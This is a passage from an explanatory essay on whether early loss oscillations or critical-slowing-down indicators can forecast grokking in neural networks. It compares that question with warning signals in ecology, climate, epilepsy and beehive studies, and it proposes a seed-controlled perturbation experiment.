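Measuring accuracy at a single step adds noise, especially in runs that oscillate. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) followed 29 seeds of a two-layer transformer. With onset defined as 99% validation accuracy, 20 of them grokked between steps 2,340 and 4,760, and the other nine between steps 5,700 and 46,880. With a threshold of 95%, the two groups merged into one. The slow group was an artefact, because oscillations after grokking had kept the accuracy from staying above 99%. A heatmap could have the same problem, since a network in the middle of a spike at step 10,000 would look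 as if it had generalised badly. The oscillations would then affect the label they are supposed to predict.

### The hyperparameters behind both maps

The main objection is that the learning rate and weight decay could produce both maps without a link between early oscillation and later grokking. The learning rate affects both how much the loss oscillates and whether and when the network generalises. In Kataria's sweep of perceptrons, nearly all networks with a weight decay of 1 or more grokked, whatever the learning rate. At a weight decay of 0.1, fewer than 60% did, and the outcome depended on the learning rate.

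A worthless signal can score well as a predictor of grokking. Suppose we train 20 networks at each of four learning rates, and the oscillation energy depends on the learning rate plus a little random variation unrelated to whether a network groks.

| Learning rate | Oscillation energy | Runs that grok |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | about 1 | 2 of 20 |
| Second | about 2 | 6 of 20 |
| Third | about 3 | 14 of 20 |
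| Highest | about 4 | 18 of 20 |

Forty runs grok and forty do not. Of the 1,600 ways to pair a grokking run with a non-grokking run, the grokking run has the higher energy in 85%, so the AUROC is 0.85. But at any one learning rate the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Across all 80 runs, the learning rate alone predicts grokking as well as the energy does, and it is known before training starts.

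One of the measures Howe tried on grokking runs was a spectral probe that needed no labels. It first gave a median warning of 34,200 steps. When he repeated the test on new runs, following a plan he had fixed in advance, the probe raised false alarms on networks that had settled into the wrong structure. After looking at individual runs, he concluded that it had mostly been detecting the changes he had made to training to shift when grokking occurred.

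The confound is strong in sweeps because the seed accounts for little of the difference between runs. Kataria reran ten of his configurations with five seeds each, and within a configuration the onset step typically varied by about 8% of its mean. Across the whole sweep, the random starting weights accounted for only 1–2% of the variation in the logarithm of the onset step. A signal's success across such a sweep is therefore mostly evidence that it can recover the settings.

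### The test that would separate them

One can separate the effect of the early loss from that of the hyperparameters by holding every hyperparameter fixed and changing only the random seed. If the energy of the early loss still ranks the runs that grok above the rest, it provides information about grokking that the hyperparameters don't.

For this the experimenter needs settings in which about half the runs grok. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports a similar rate for a network of 12,000 parameters trained to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10. With 2,000 training examples, four of ten seeds passed the study's 70% accuracy threshold, and with 3,000 all ten did. The experimenter can therefore adjust the success rate by changing the size of the training set. One run took about 67 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 200 seeds would take under four hours.

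That network generalises shortly after it memorises, so the result would bear more on generalisation than on long delays. Kataria's perceptrons have longer delays. At a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, near the edge of the region where grokking occurs, the onset step varied by up to 18% between seeds, and whether a network grokked within 150,000 steps could depend on chance. Each run there also takes far more compute.

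The experimenter would fix the filter, the window and the direction of the alarm in advance. They would leave out any network that had not memorised its training data by step 400 and any that had already generalised. They would calculate the AUROC separately at each setting, since pooling the settings would bring the confound back. They could also score a simpler predictor, such as the loss at step 400, to check whether the Fourier transform improves on it.

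Ten seeds are too few. For a signal with no information, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of grokking and non-grokking runs. With 20 of each it is 0.09, so a worthless signal would often score anywhere between 0.32 and 0.68. With 100 of each, the range narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58.

Even a good early signal might be far from perfect. In the same study, changing only the number of CPU threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and hence the rounding, reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. Moving from a CPU to a GPU reversed it for 19 of 100. If two runs with the same seed but opposite outcomes have early loss curves too similar to tell apart, any forecast from those curves will be the same for both runs and wrong for one. The error rate would then be at least 8% in the first comparison and 9.5%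 in the second. An experimenter would also have to keep the machine and the thread count fixed.

The closest test so far concerns a different ability. Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different seeds, and recorded when each learned to continue a sequence that it had already seen earlier in the text, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the models by when they learned to do this, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But he had chosen its threshold with hindsight, and it typically fired only 50 steps before the event, too late to be of much use. An alarm based on a part of the network that forms earlier ranked the models equally well and fired 975 steps ahead. Howe's loss alarm used the level of the loss, so it doesn't test whether oscillations at the very start of training would have done better.

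### The idea since 2023

No published replication of the heatmap experiment, or test of it across seeds, appears to exist as of December 2026. The abstract that Notsawo and colleagues presented in 2024 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, still states that certain early oscillations forecast grokking. Even so, *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026), which covers 45 articles selected from 241, repeats the claim. It describes networks as generalising when the loss and accuracy "quickly oscillate", whereas Notsawo and colleagues wrote of low frequencies. It notes that other researchers have seen grokking without slingshots, but does not question the forecast.

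Other papers with similar titles measure different things. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) also applies Fourier analysis to training, but it analyses changes in the network's weights and predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. The study reports that its measure tracked this gap better than older measures based on the size of the weights. It examines how well networks generalise on ordinary benchmarks and does not address long delays before generalisation. The "spectral" in the title of Wang and colleagues' paper refers to a simple dynamical model fitted to a network's outputs.

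Howe comes closest to independently checking the oscillation signal. He describes it as a single number for predicting whether a run will grok and lists it among the baselines for his benchmark of 466 grokking runs, but he reports no score for it in his paper.

Many existing logs are too sparse to fill this gap. Detecting an oscillation with a period of 20 steps requires recording the loss more often than every 10 steps. If the loss were logged every 100 steps, each entry would fall at the same point in the oscillation's cycle, so the log would not show it.

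## What warning signs precede sudden changes in other systems?

Clear lakes turn murky, fish stocks collapse and ice ages end, often abruptly and after a long period in which little seems to change. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for statistical signs that such a shift is near, and several proposed warning signs for grokking borrow their methods. Unlike the energy of early loss oscillations, these signs are derived from a mathematical argument, which can also be used to work out when they should not appear.

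A critical transition is an abrupt change in a system's state that occurs when a slowly changing condition passes a threshold. The condition might be the amount of phosphorus in a lake or the size of the catch in a fishery.

### A stable state that vanishes

The standard model is the fold bifurcation,

dx/dt = μ − x²,

where x is the state of the system and μ is the slowly changing condition. For positive μ, x stands still at two values, √μ and −√μ. Above √μ it falls and between the two values it rises, so √μ is a stable state to which the system returns after a small disturbance. The other value, −√μ, is a boundary. Once a disturbance pushes x below it, x keeps falling. In a real system it would settle in some other state, such as a depleted fishery.

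To see how fast the system recovers, write x = √μ + y, where y is a small deviation from the stable state. Then

dy/dt = μ − (√μ + y)² = −2√μ·y − y².

For small y the last term is negligible, and the deviation shrinks at the rate k = 2√μ. It halves in 0.35 time units at μ = 1 and in 3.5 units at μ = 0.01. As μ falls, the stable state and the boundary also move closer together. They merge at μ = 0, where the recovery rate reaches zero. For μ < 0, x falls from any starting point.

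A system may not recover when the small change that triggered its collapse is reversed. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, simulated vegetation that collapses when the grazing rate rises above about 2.6. The vegetation recovers only if the grazing rate falls to a second, lower threshold.

### Slower recovery, larger fluctuations

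The warning signs arise because the system recovers from disturbances more and more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down. The most direct way to detect it is to disturb the system slightly, time its return, and repeat the test as conditions change. In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) did this with a laser, which starts to emit light when the power supplied to it passes a threshold. They disturbed it briefly 100 times at each power setting. Individual responses varied widely near the threshold, but on average they lasted longest there.

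Nobody can kick the climate in this way, but natural disturbances do much the same job. Suppose that an observer records the system at regular intervals Δt and that one random shock hits it per interval. Between shocks, a deviation shrinks by the factor φ = exp(−kΔt), so

yₙ₊₁ = φyₙ + σεₙ,

where εₙ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is the typical size of a shock. Two quantities follow from this equation:

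- **Autocorrelation.** The correlation between one observation and the next is φ. It approaches 1 as k approaches 0, because less of each deviation disappears before the next observation.
- **Variance.** If the fluctuations have a steady variance V, then V = φ²V + σ², because each new shock is independent of the deviation already there. Hence V = σ²/(1 − φ²), which grows without limit as φ approaches 1.

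Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, set out this derivation in a review that applied it to ecosystems, climate, epilepsy and financial markets. With Δt = 1, the formulas give:

| Recovery rate k | Value of μ in the fold model | Autocorrelation φ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.2σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 5.5σ² |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.99 | 50σ² |

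As the second column shows, much of the signal can come late. If μ falls steadily from 0.25 to 0, the variance less than doubles over the first 90% of the decline, then rises another 2.6-fold over the next 9%. A chance shock may tip the system over before the variance rises most steeply. Scheffer and colleagues warn that shocks often cause such early transitions, and that the signals therefore give little information about exactly when a transition will occur.

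The two indicators should rise together, since both depend on k. Variance can also rise because the shocks have become larger. Doubling σ quadruples the variance but leaves the autocorrelation unchanged, so variance alone is weak evidence of slowing down.

The measured autocorrelation also depends on how often the system is sampled. At a recovery rate of k = 0.1, an observer who records the system once per time unit measures an autocorrelation of 0.90. One who records it every 50 units measures 0.007, and would notice the slowing only when k was much smaller. Measurement errors lower the autocorrelation further, so researchers look for a rising trend rather than a particular value.

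### From a record to an alarm

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues describe the usual procedure and illustrate it with a simulated record of 970 observations that ends just before the vegetation collapses.

1. Put the observations at equal intervals and cut off the record before the transition, because the jump itself would inflate every indicator.
2. Remove the slow trend. They subtracted a smoothed version of the curve, made by averaging each point with its neighbours. A drifting mean makes successive values resemble each other even if the system recovers quickly.
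3. Take a window half as long as the record, here 485 points, and calculate the autocorrelation and the variance inside it. Slide the window forward one point at a time and repeat.
4. Measure whether the indicator rises. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of time points. It is the share of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower, so it runs from −1 to 1.
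5. Estimate how often a trend that strong would arise by chance.

In the simulated record, tau for the autocorrelation was 0.94 after they removed the trend.

The last step needs care because neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points, so the indicator drifts smoothly up or down even when nothing is changing. Standard significance tests for tau assume independent points, so the result is nearly always significant in a long record. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* describes a simulated stable system whose autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.7.

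Researchers can use surrogate data to estimate the false-alarm rate. They fit a simple model with constant properties to the record, use it to generate perhaps 1,000 artificial records, and analyze each in the same way as the real one. The estimate is the share of artificial records with a tau at least as high as the real one. It is only as good as the model, and it depends on the smoothing and the window, so Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with many combinations of the two.

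In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) applied an earlier version of the procedure to eight ancient climate shifts, including the end of the last four glaciations and the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago. They used chemical and dust records from ice and sea-floor sediment. Autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts, with tau between 0.17 and 0.83. Comparison with surrogates showed that about half of these trends could have been chance, but the three strongest, which came from the three most detailed records, were unlikely to be. They estimated the probability of getting the whole set by chance at about 0.003.

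Rising trends are hard to tell from chance even in systems that satisfy the theory. *Quantifying Limits* fitted two models to each of three records. The first model had a constant recovery rate, and in the second the system approached a fold. The paper then generated 500 artificial records from each model and tested two methods of telling the groups apart. One used the trend in variance, and the other calculated how much better the second model fitted each record than the first did.

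| Record | Observations | TPR at an FPR of 5%: variance trend | TPR at an FPR of 5%: model fit | FPR at a TPR of 90%: variance trend | FPR at a TPR of 90%: model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

The ice-core record contained enough information to separate the two cases perfectly, but the variance trend did little better than chance. The model fit has an advantage because the artificial records came from the same models it compares, whereas nobody knows the right model for a real system.

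### Shifts without a warning, and warnings without a shift

The derivation assumes that a condition changes slowly, that the shocks are small, and that the system's own recovery weakens as it approaches the threshold. Many natural systems do not meet these assumptions, and it is far from obvious that neural network training does.

Noise alone can push a system over the boundary while μ stays constant. The recovery rate doesn't change, so there is no slowing down to detect. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) describe how the wait for a deviation of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), while the time the excursion itself takes grows only as log(L/σ). Going from L = 2σ to L = 4σ multiplies the wait by about 160,000 but only doubles the excursion's duration. Chance transitions are therefore rare, but they happen quickly and leave little time to react.

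When conditions change quickly, slowing down can appear too late to serve as a warning. When Marconi and colleagues raised a laser's power steadily instead of holding it at each setting, the slowest response came after the power had passed the threshold, so an alarm based on it would have gone off too late. Their theory put the delay at 1.6% of the threshold power for the slowest of three ramps and 6.4% for one four times as fast, and the measurements partly agreed.

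A system can also become more likely to change suddenly while it recovers faster from shocks. Its state is like a ball in a valley, pushed about by random shocks. In the fold model, the valley becomes flatter and shallower. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, considered a valley that becomes narrower while its walls keep their height. The steeper sides push the ball back faster, so variance and autocorrelation fall, but the edge is also closer. If the width halves, escapes happen four times as fast. They simulated 5,000 populations on a shrinking territory. Both indicators dropped by more than half, which anyone watching for slowing down would have taken as a sign of growing stability, but every population had collapsed by time 871.

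A fall in the indicators is not enough to signal danger, because they fall in the same way when the valley deepens as it narrows, which makes the system safer. Titus and colleagues conclude that neither a rise nor a fall is a reliable warning without a good model of the system.

A system's recovery from disturbances can slow down without an abrupt change following. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) review a model in which a prey population declines smoothly as predators take more of it. Recovery slows and then speeds up again, without the system crossing a threshold. Variance and autocorrelation rise and then fall, and the rise may look the same as one before a collapse. These indicators also rise before a transcritical bifurcation, in which a population declines smoothly to zero instead of dropping suddenly.

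The review also covers abrupt shifts with no slowing down beforehand, including models of chaotic populations in which variance falls before extinction. Whether the indicators rise can also depend on what is measured. In one model of juvenile fish, adult fish and their predators, the indicators rose only in the number of juveniles, and only when random shocks affected juveniles alone.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

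Much of the early evidence came from historical records that researchers chose because the system had collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a mistake in a California criminal trial. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The prosecution treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But among millions of people, an innocent person may well match, and the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

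An indicator that rose before known collapses does not necessarily predict collapse, because it may also rise when no collapse follows. A sample of only collapses gives no false-positive rate, and neither does a plot of only the training runs that grokked.

Studying only systems that collapsed can also create the warning pattern. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that has a healthy state but dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, and 266 populations died out by chance. Over the periods just before collapse, Kendall's tau for both variance and autocorrelation was skewed toward positive values compared with the full set of runs. To die out by chance, a population must first take a rapid series of steps in the same direction. Those steps resemble each other, which raises the autocorrelation, and they lead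 far from the average, which raises the variance.

The ecologist John Drake suggested that this bias might help forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings responded in a 2013 paper by repeating the analysis on a system with only one stable state, which therefore cannot collapse into another. They generated 20,000 records and selected those that contained an unusually large deviation. Tau was again biased toward positive values. The bias accompanies any large deviation, including those that end with a return to normal. At the time of the supposed warning, a return to normal is more likely than a collapse.

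The eight climate records are open to the same objection, since each ends in a shift. As precautions, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues chose the events before analysing them and left out data from the transitions themselves. They used surrogates to test whether constant conditions could produce such trends in a typical record, but a record that ends in a chance escape is not typical. The probability of 0.003 therefore does not rule out that some of the shifts happened by chance.

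Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid the problem if the researcher analyses every run. Grokking researchers can do this easily, because they can repeat a training run hundreds of times and keep the ones that fail to grok.

### Tests on lakes, brains and beehives

Controlled experiments have produced some of the best evidence for the theory. The review by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings describes laboratory populations of yeast and cyanobacteria that recovered more slowly as they neared a fold. In a field experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added top predators to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake as a control. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing, but the change was already under way by then, and the experiment compared only one altered lake with one control.

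Results are more mixed when nobody controls the transition. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to recognise approaching transitions in a simple simulated magnet. It transferred well to simulations of desert vegetation (AUROC up to 0.94) and sea ice (up to 0.97). On abrupt shifts in four large climate models, the AUROC ranged from 0.9 to below 0.5. They suggest that many of those shifts were not critical transitions, in which case the network had no approaching transition to detect.

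Scheffer and colleagues had illustrated the theory with a brain recording in which the variance rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) tested the idea on 2,056 hours of recordings from 28 patients, which covered 105 seizures and about 1,650 electrode sites inside the skull. For each site, they measured how well variance and autocorrelation separated the four hours before a seizure from the rest of the recording. They then shuffled the intervals between seizures to create 19 sets of false seizure times per patient, and counted a site only if the real times gave a better separation than all 19.

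Only 235 sites passed the test for autocorrelation and 190 for variance, and at most of these the indicators were lower before seizures, the reverse of what slowing down predicts. Only two or three patients showed signs of slowing down, at 1–2% of their recording sites. Both indicators also rose and fell within four-hour periods far from any seizure, and followed a strong 24-hour rhythm. A researcher who looked only at the hours before a few seizures could easily have found a convincing rise.

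*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) examined three mathematical models of a honey bee colony. In all three, rising mortality among foraging bees leads to a transcritical bifurcation, so critical slowing down should occur. But in simulations of a colony with random disturbances, the indicators needed about 1,600 days of data to show a significant trend. With one year of data, they showed no lasting trend.

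They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and collapsed, while five received treatment and survived.

| Indicator | AUROC, daily averages | AUROC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group, the AUROC of an uninformative signal has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so none of these values differs clearly from 0.5. The experiment is too small to show that the indicators are useless or that mean temperature is better.

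Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. Even the best indicator, the mean, predicted collapse poorly. Proverbio and colleagues chose its threshold with hindsight and required the signal to stay above it for five days. With daily averages, this method gave a warning for all five hives that survived but only three of the five that collapsed. With readings every 20 minutes, it gave a warning for all ten.

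## Is grokking the kind of change that gives such warnings?

The theory of critical transitions helped inspire the search for early signs of grokking. Irina Rish, a co-author of the Notsawo paper, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the intuition came from physics, climate and the brain, where some quantity "usually tends to have high variance and oscillates" before a major transition. The theory applies to neural networks only if training has the same three features: a stable state, a condition that slowly weakens it, and small random disturbances.

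The obvious candidate for the stable state is the network that has just memorised its training examples. Its loss is near zero, so the gradient hardly moves its weights. But a network with 400,000 weights can fit a few thousand examples in many ways, and a disturbance may move it from one such solution to another without raising the loss. Only weight decay moves the weights in those directions, so recovery is slow from the start.

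The slowly changing condition is harder to find, because the experimenter usually keeps the learning rate and weight decay constant. The usual candidate is the size of the weights. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, AdamW shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, which would halve it in about 700 steps if no gradient opposed the decay. This candidate doesn't fit the fold model exactly, because the model's condition changes independently of the system's state, and the weights are that state. The theory can still serve as an approximation if the network's fit to the training data readjusts much faster than the weights shrink.

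Mini-batches supply the disturbances, since each one gives a slightly different gradient.

### Thresholds in the amount of data

Some theories include a point where the memorising solution becomes unstable, but a single run doesn't cross it. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a simple linear classifier in which an overfitting and a generalising solution exchange stability when the ratio of input dimensions to training examples is 1/2. Near that ratio, the loss landscape is almost flat in some directions, and training can stay arbitrarily long near an almost stable solution. The paper attributes the delay in generalisation to critical slowing down.

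*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds a similar slowdown in another simple model, at the point where the model has just enough freedom to fit every training example. For a linear model that learns to imitate another linear model, *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) shows that the training loss decays late in training at a rate of about 4η₀(1 − √λ)², where η₀ is the learning rate and λ is the ratio of input dimensions to examples. Lowering λ from 1.1 to 1.003 makes the decay about 1,000 times slower.

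The experimenter fixes these ratios before training starts, so the slowness varies between runs but does not build up during a run. A monitor would detect slow recovery from the start of the wait before generalisation. It would probably detect the same in a run that is just on the wrong side of the threshold and will never generalise.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, also study a transition driven by the number of examples, the noise or the width of the network. They train networks until their statistics stop changing, so the transition does not depend on training time. It is first-order, like the change from water to vapour. New solutions appear alongside the old one, which can remain stable, and partway through the transition some neurons have learned the target's structure while others have not.

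Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report experimental evidence of a sharp threshold in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained a transformer of fixed size on addition modulo various primes, varying the share of examples used for training and running 50 seeds for each combination of prime and training share. They then measured how strongly the variation in the network's internal representations was concentrated in five leading directions. This concentration changed at a training share of about 0.39 to 0.42, and the change was sharper for larger primes. The variance between seeds also peaked in that range, and the peak grew with the prime without levelling off, which is evidence against a smooth change. They could not determine whether the transition was first-order.

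This is a rise in variance near a threshold, as the theory predicts. But Bi and colleagues measured it across many networks at the end of training, so someone watching a single run with a fixed training fraction would not see it.

### Escape over a barrier

A network could also leave a memorising state that stays stable throughout, if random disturbances eventually push it over a barrier in the loss. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, set up such a trap in a linear network with three layers and 170 weights, on data with two features to learn. Raising the L2 penalty, which is equivalent to weight decay for plain gradient descent, made the network lose one feature, and it stayed stuck when they lowered the penalty again. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs from a random start and in about 5,500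 from the trap.

They then varied the learning rate, running 50 seeds at each of five values. The physics of escape over a barrier predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time increases linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. A straight line fit the results closely (R² = 0.991).

Because Ersoy and Wiesner kept the penalty constant, variance and autocorrelation should not have risen before the network's transition, just as they do not rise before the chance transitions that Boettiger and Hastings describe. Ersoy and Wiesner did not measure either quantity. According to *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), slowing down may also be weak or absent when conditions change too fast for the system to follow, which could happen if the weights shrink quickly.

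The experiments differ considerably from ordinary grokking. The runs with plenty of data lacked the large gap between training and test error. The one run with such a gap had 25 training examples and a batch size of 64, so each batch would normally contain the whole training set and there would be no mini-batch noise to drive an escape. The paper also describes the two-feature state as the best one at the penalty used in the main experiment, but its formulas give a penalised loss for the weaker feature of 0.340 if the network has learned it and 0.320 if it has not.

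Ordinary grokking also happens without mini-batch noise. The networks of Notsawo and colleagues grokked while training on the full data at every step. The timing of grokking is also too regular for escape over a single barrier. Such an escape is memoryless: a network that has waited 5,000 steps is no more likely to escape at the next step than one that has waited 100. The standard deviation of the waiting time therefore equals its mean. In Kataria's sweep, the standard deviation of the onset step across seeds was typically about 8% of the mean. A chain of smaller escapes would be more regular, but it would take about 150 in a row, with equal average waiting times, to reach 8%.

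Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for a different kind of barrier, a scarcity of weight settings between memorising and generalising. They found none in transformers trained on arithmetic, and present this as a challenge to the first-order account. They liken memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and generalisation to the glass slowly settling. Glasses typically relax more slowly as they age. If the comparison holds, autocorrelation could rise after memorisation in any run, even one that never generalises.

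### Steady change behind an abrupt curve

The third possibility is that nothing abrupt happens inside the network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* describes a small transformer that developed a general method for addition over thousands of epochs while its test loss stayed flat.

Miller and colleagues' linear model shows how a smooth change can produce a jump in accuracy. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below 10⁻¹⁰, so at a test loss of L the accuracy is erf(√(10⁻¹⁰/2L)), where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve.

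| Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 25% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 68% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 99.8% |

If the loss starts at 1 and falls tenfold every 1,000 steps, accuracy takes 8,000 steps to reach 8% and another 3,000 to reach 99.8%. The model has no noise, and no state loses its stability. Miller and colleagues also found that the jump became less steep as the delay grew. The same was true of perceptrons trained to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, with irrelevant bits added to lengthen the delay.

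Even a model with a genuine phase transition in its test error may give no sign of slowing down. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solve one exactly. Every positive example lies above ε and every negative one below −ε, and the model has only to place a cut-off b between them. During training, b approaches a final value b*, which depends on the training examples:

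b(t) = b* + (b(0) − b*)·exp(−(1 + λ₂)t),

where λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty. The test error falls to exactly zero when b enters the gap between the classes, which Žunkovič and Ilievski classify as a second-order transition.

Suppose that ε is 0.1, b starts at 1 and there is no penalty. If b* is 0.09, the model generalises perfectly at t = 4.5, and if b* is 0.11 it never does. But b recovers from a disturbance at the same rate in both runs, and that rate doesn't change at the transition, so measuring recovery can't distinguish them. If grokking works like this, a useful signal has to measure progress toward the generalising solution.

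### How close anyone has come to a direct test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked the variance and autocorrelation of a network's loss, weights or outputs through both grokking and non-grokking runs. Nor does any appear to have measured how quickly a network recovers from small disturbances during the delay before it generalizes.

Hennick and Corlouer come closest to answering this question in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. They build a matrix from pairs of data points and track its eigenvalues over a sliding window of training. They prove that one statistic of these eigenvalues, the "spectral heat capacity", gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down, and they tried it on grokking and three other settings. But it isn't settled that grokking is a second-order transition. Howe also points out that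 Hennick and Corlouer report no lead time, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler signals.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes its results as consistent with critical slowing down. It measures spectral entropy, which is how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over different directions, and fits the time left until grokking as a power of the entropy's distance from a threshold, with an exponent of 1.65. The fit used only runs that grokked and explained 54% of the variance in 1,428 measurements from ten seeds. Taken literally, the exponent means that the entropy changes faster as it nears the threshold, about 4.5 times as fast when the distance is a tenth as large. The fit also doesn't measure how the network recovers from a disturbance.

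*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025) does measure a variance: how much a network's accuracy varies when dropout switches off random parts of it. This variance is the spread across different random dropouts at one moment in training, not a fluctuation over time. The perturbation experiment by Wang and colleagues concerns their own signal, the reconstruction residual.

Other studies look for criticality in avalanches, cascades in which a large gradient on one weight spills over to others under an artificial rule. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, fits the size of the largest avalanche as N^D, where N is the number of weights, and reports that D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 at the transition. The task was XOR, which has only four possible inputs, all used for both training and testing, so there was no delayed generalisation to predict.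 Wang adds that a companion study found the same pattern in a transformer trained on modular addition, with separate test examples. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) also uses D to locate the transition in time. But estimating D requires networks of several sizes, so it can't be monitored in a single run.

### Drift and missing noise

The standard indicators are hard to apply to a training run because the run is never stationary. The weights shrink, the loss drifts and the optimiser's running averages change, whether or not the run groks. A long window picks up this drift, while a short one gives a poor estimate of the indicators. Suppose a disturbance takes 100 steps to fade to about a third of its size. A window 20 times as long, a reasonable minimum for estimating autocorrelation, covers 2,000 steps, during which weight decay alone, at the usual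 settings, would shrink the weights by 86%. In the addition run of Notsawo and colleagues, the entire wait before grokking lasted about 6,700 steps.

The noise also shrinks as the network fits its examples more closely, because the gradients of individual examples get smaller, and so do the differences between mini-batches. If the typical shock fell to a third of its size while the autocorrelation φ rose from 0.90 to 0.99, the variance would barely change. The smaller shocks would not hide the rise in autocorrelation, at least if the shocks are independent.

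Recording only the loss also leaves the sign of φ ambiguous. Notsawo and colleagues describe grokking runs as alternating between stable and unstable regimes, and they attribute the instability to steps that overshoot. As overshooting approaches the point of instability, φ tends to −1 instead of 1, because each deviation lands on the opposite side of the valley. In a simple valley, the loss depends on the square of the deviation, so if the shocks are Gaussian, the loss's autocorrelation from one step to the next is φ², which is 0.81 whether φ is 0.9 or −0.9. The experimenter therefore has to record some weights or outputs as well, at every step.

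Full-batch runs have almost no noise to analyse, because every step uses the same data, leaving only rounding errors and any dropout. The variance then mostly reflects drift and overshooting, so the network could be losing stability without the random fluctuations that would make this visible.

### The missing experiment

Deliberately disturbing the network avoids both problems. An experimenter could train 200 seeds with identical settings, chosen so that about half of them grok. Every 500 steps after memorisation, they would copy the network and its optimiser state, shift the copy's weights slightly, and train both networks on the same mini-batches for 200 steps. The distance between the two networks' outputs on a fixed set of inputs would show how quickly the disturbance fades. Drift and mini-batch noise affect both networks almost equally, so their effects largely cancel out. The method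 also works in full-batch runs, and would add about 40% to the training steps after memorisation.

A random shift could easily miss the one direction in which stability is failing, because in a network with 400,000 weights only about 0.16% of the shift's length lies in any given direction. A second disturbance could shrink all the weights slightly, since weight decay pushes the network that way. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* did something similar once per run, multiplying all weights by 0.9 at the moment of memorisation and leaving the optimiser's records unchanged. The experimenter should also halve each disturbance and check that the recovery rate stays the same, because the theory covers only small deviations.

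The most informative controls are runs that fail to grok under the same settings with a different random seed. Xu used runs without weight decay, which are easier to produce but differ from the grokking runs from the start. One intervention in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* gives a closer match. It froze the overall size of the weights from memorisation onwards, so a treated run can share its whole history up to that point with an untreated one.

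| If grokking happens because | Recovery in grokking runs | Recovery in non-grokking runs |
|---|---|---|
| the memorising state loses stability during the run | slows as onset approaches | does not slow in this way |
| the run is close to a threshold in the amount of data | slow throughout the wait | also slow |
| noise drives an escape | constant | constant |
| a generalising solution grows steadily | need not change | need not change |

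Only the first row would give a usable alarm. The experimenter should compare runs from every seed at fixed steps after memorisation. Taking only the runs that grokked, aligning them at the onset of grokking and looking back would repeat the mistake Boettiger and Hastings found in studies of collapsed populations, where choosing populations because they had collapsed was enough to produce rising indicators.

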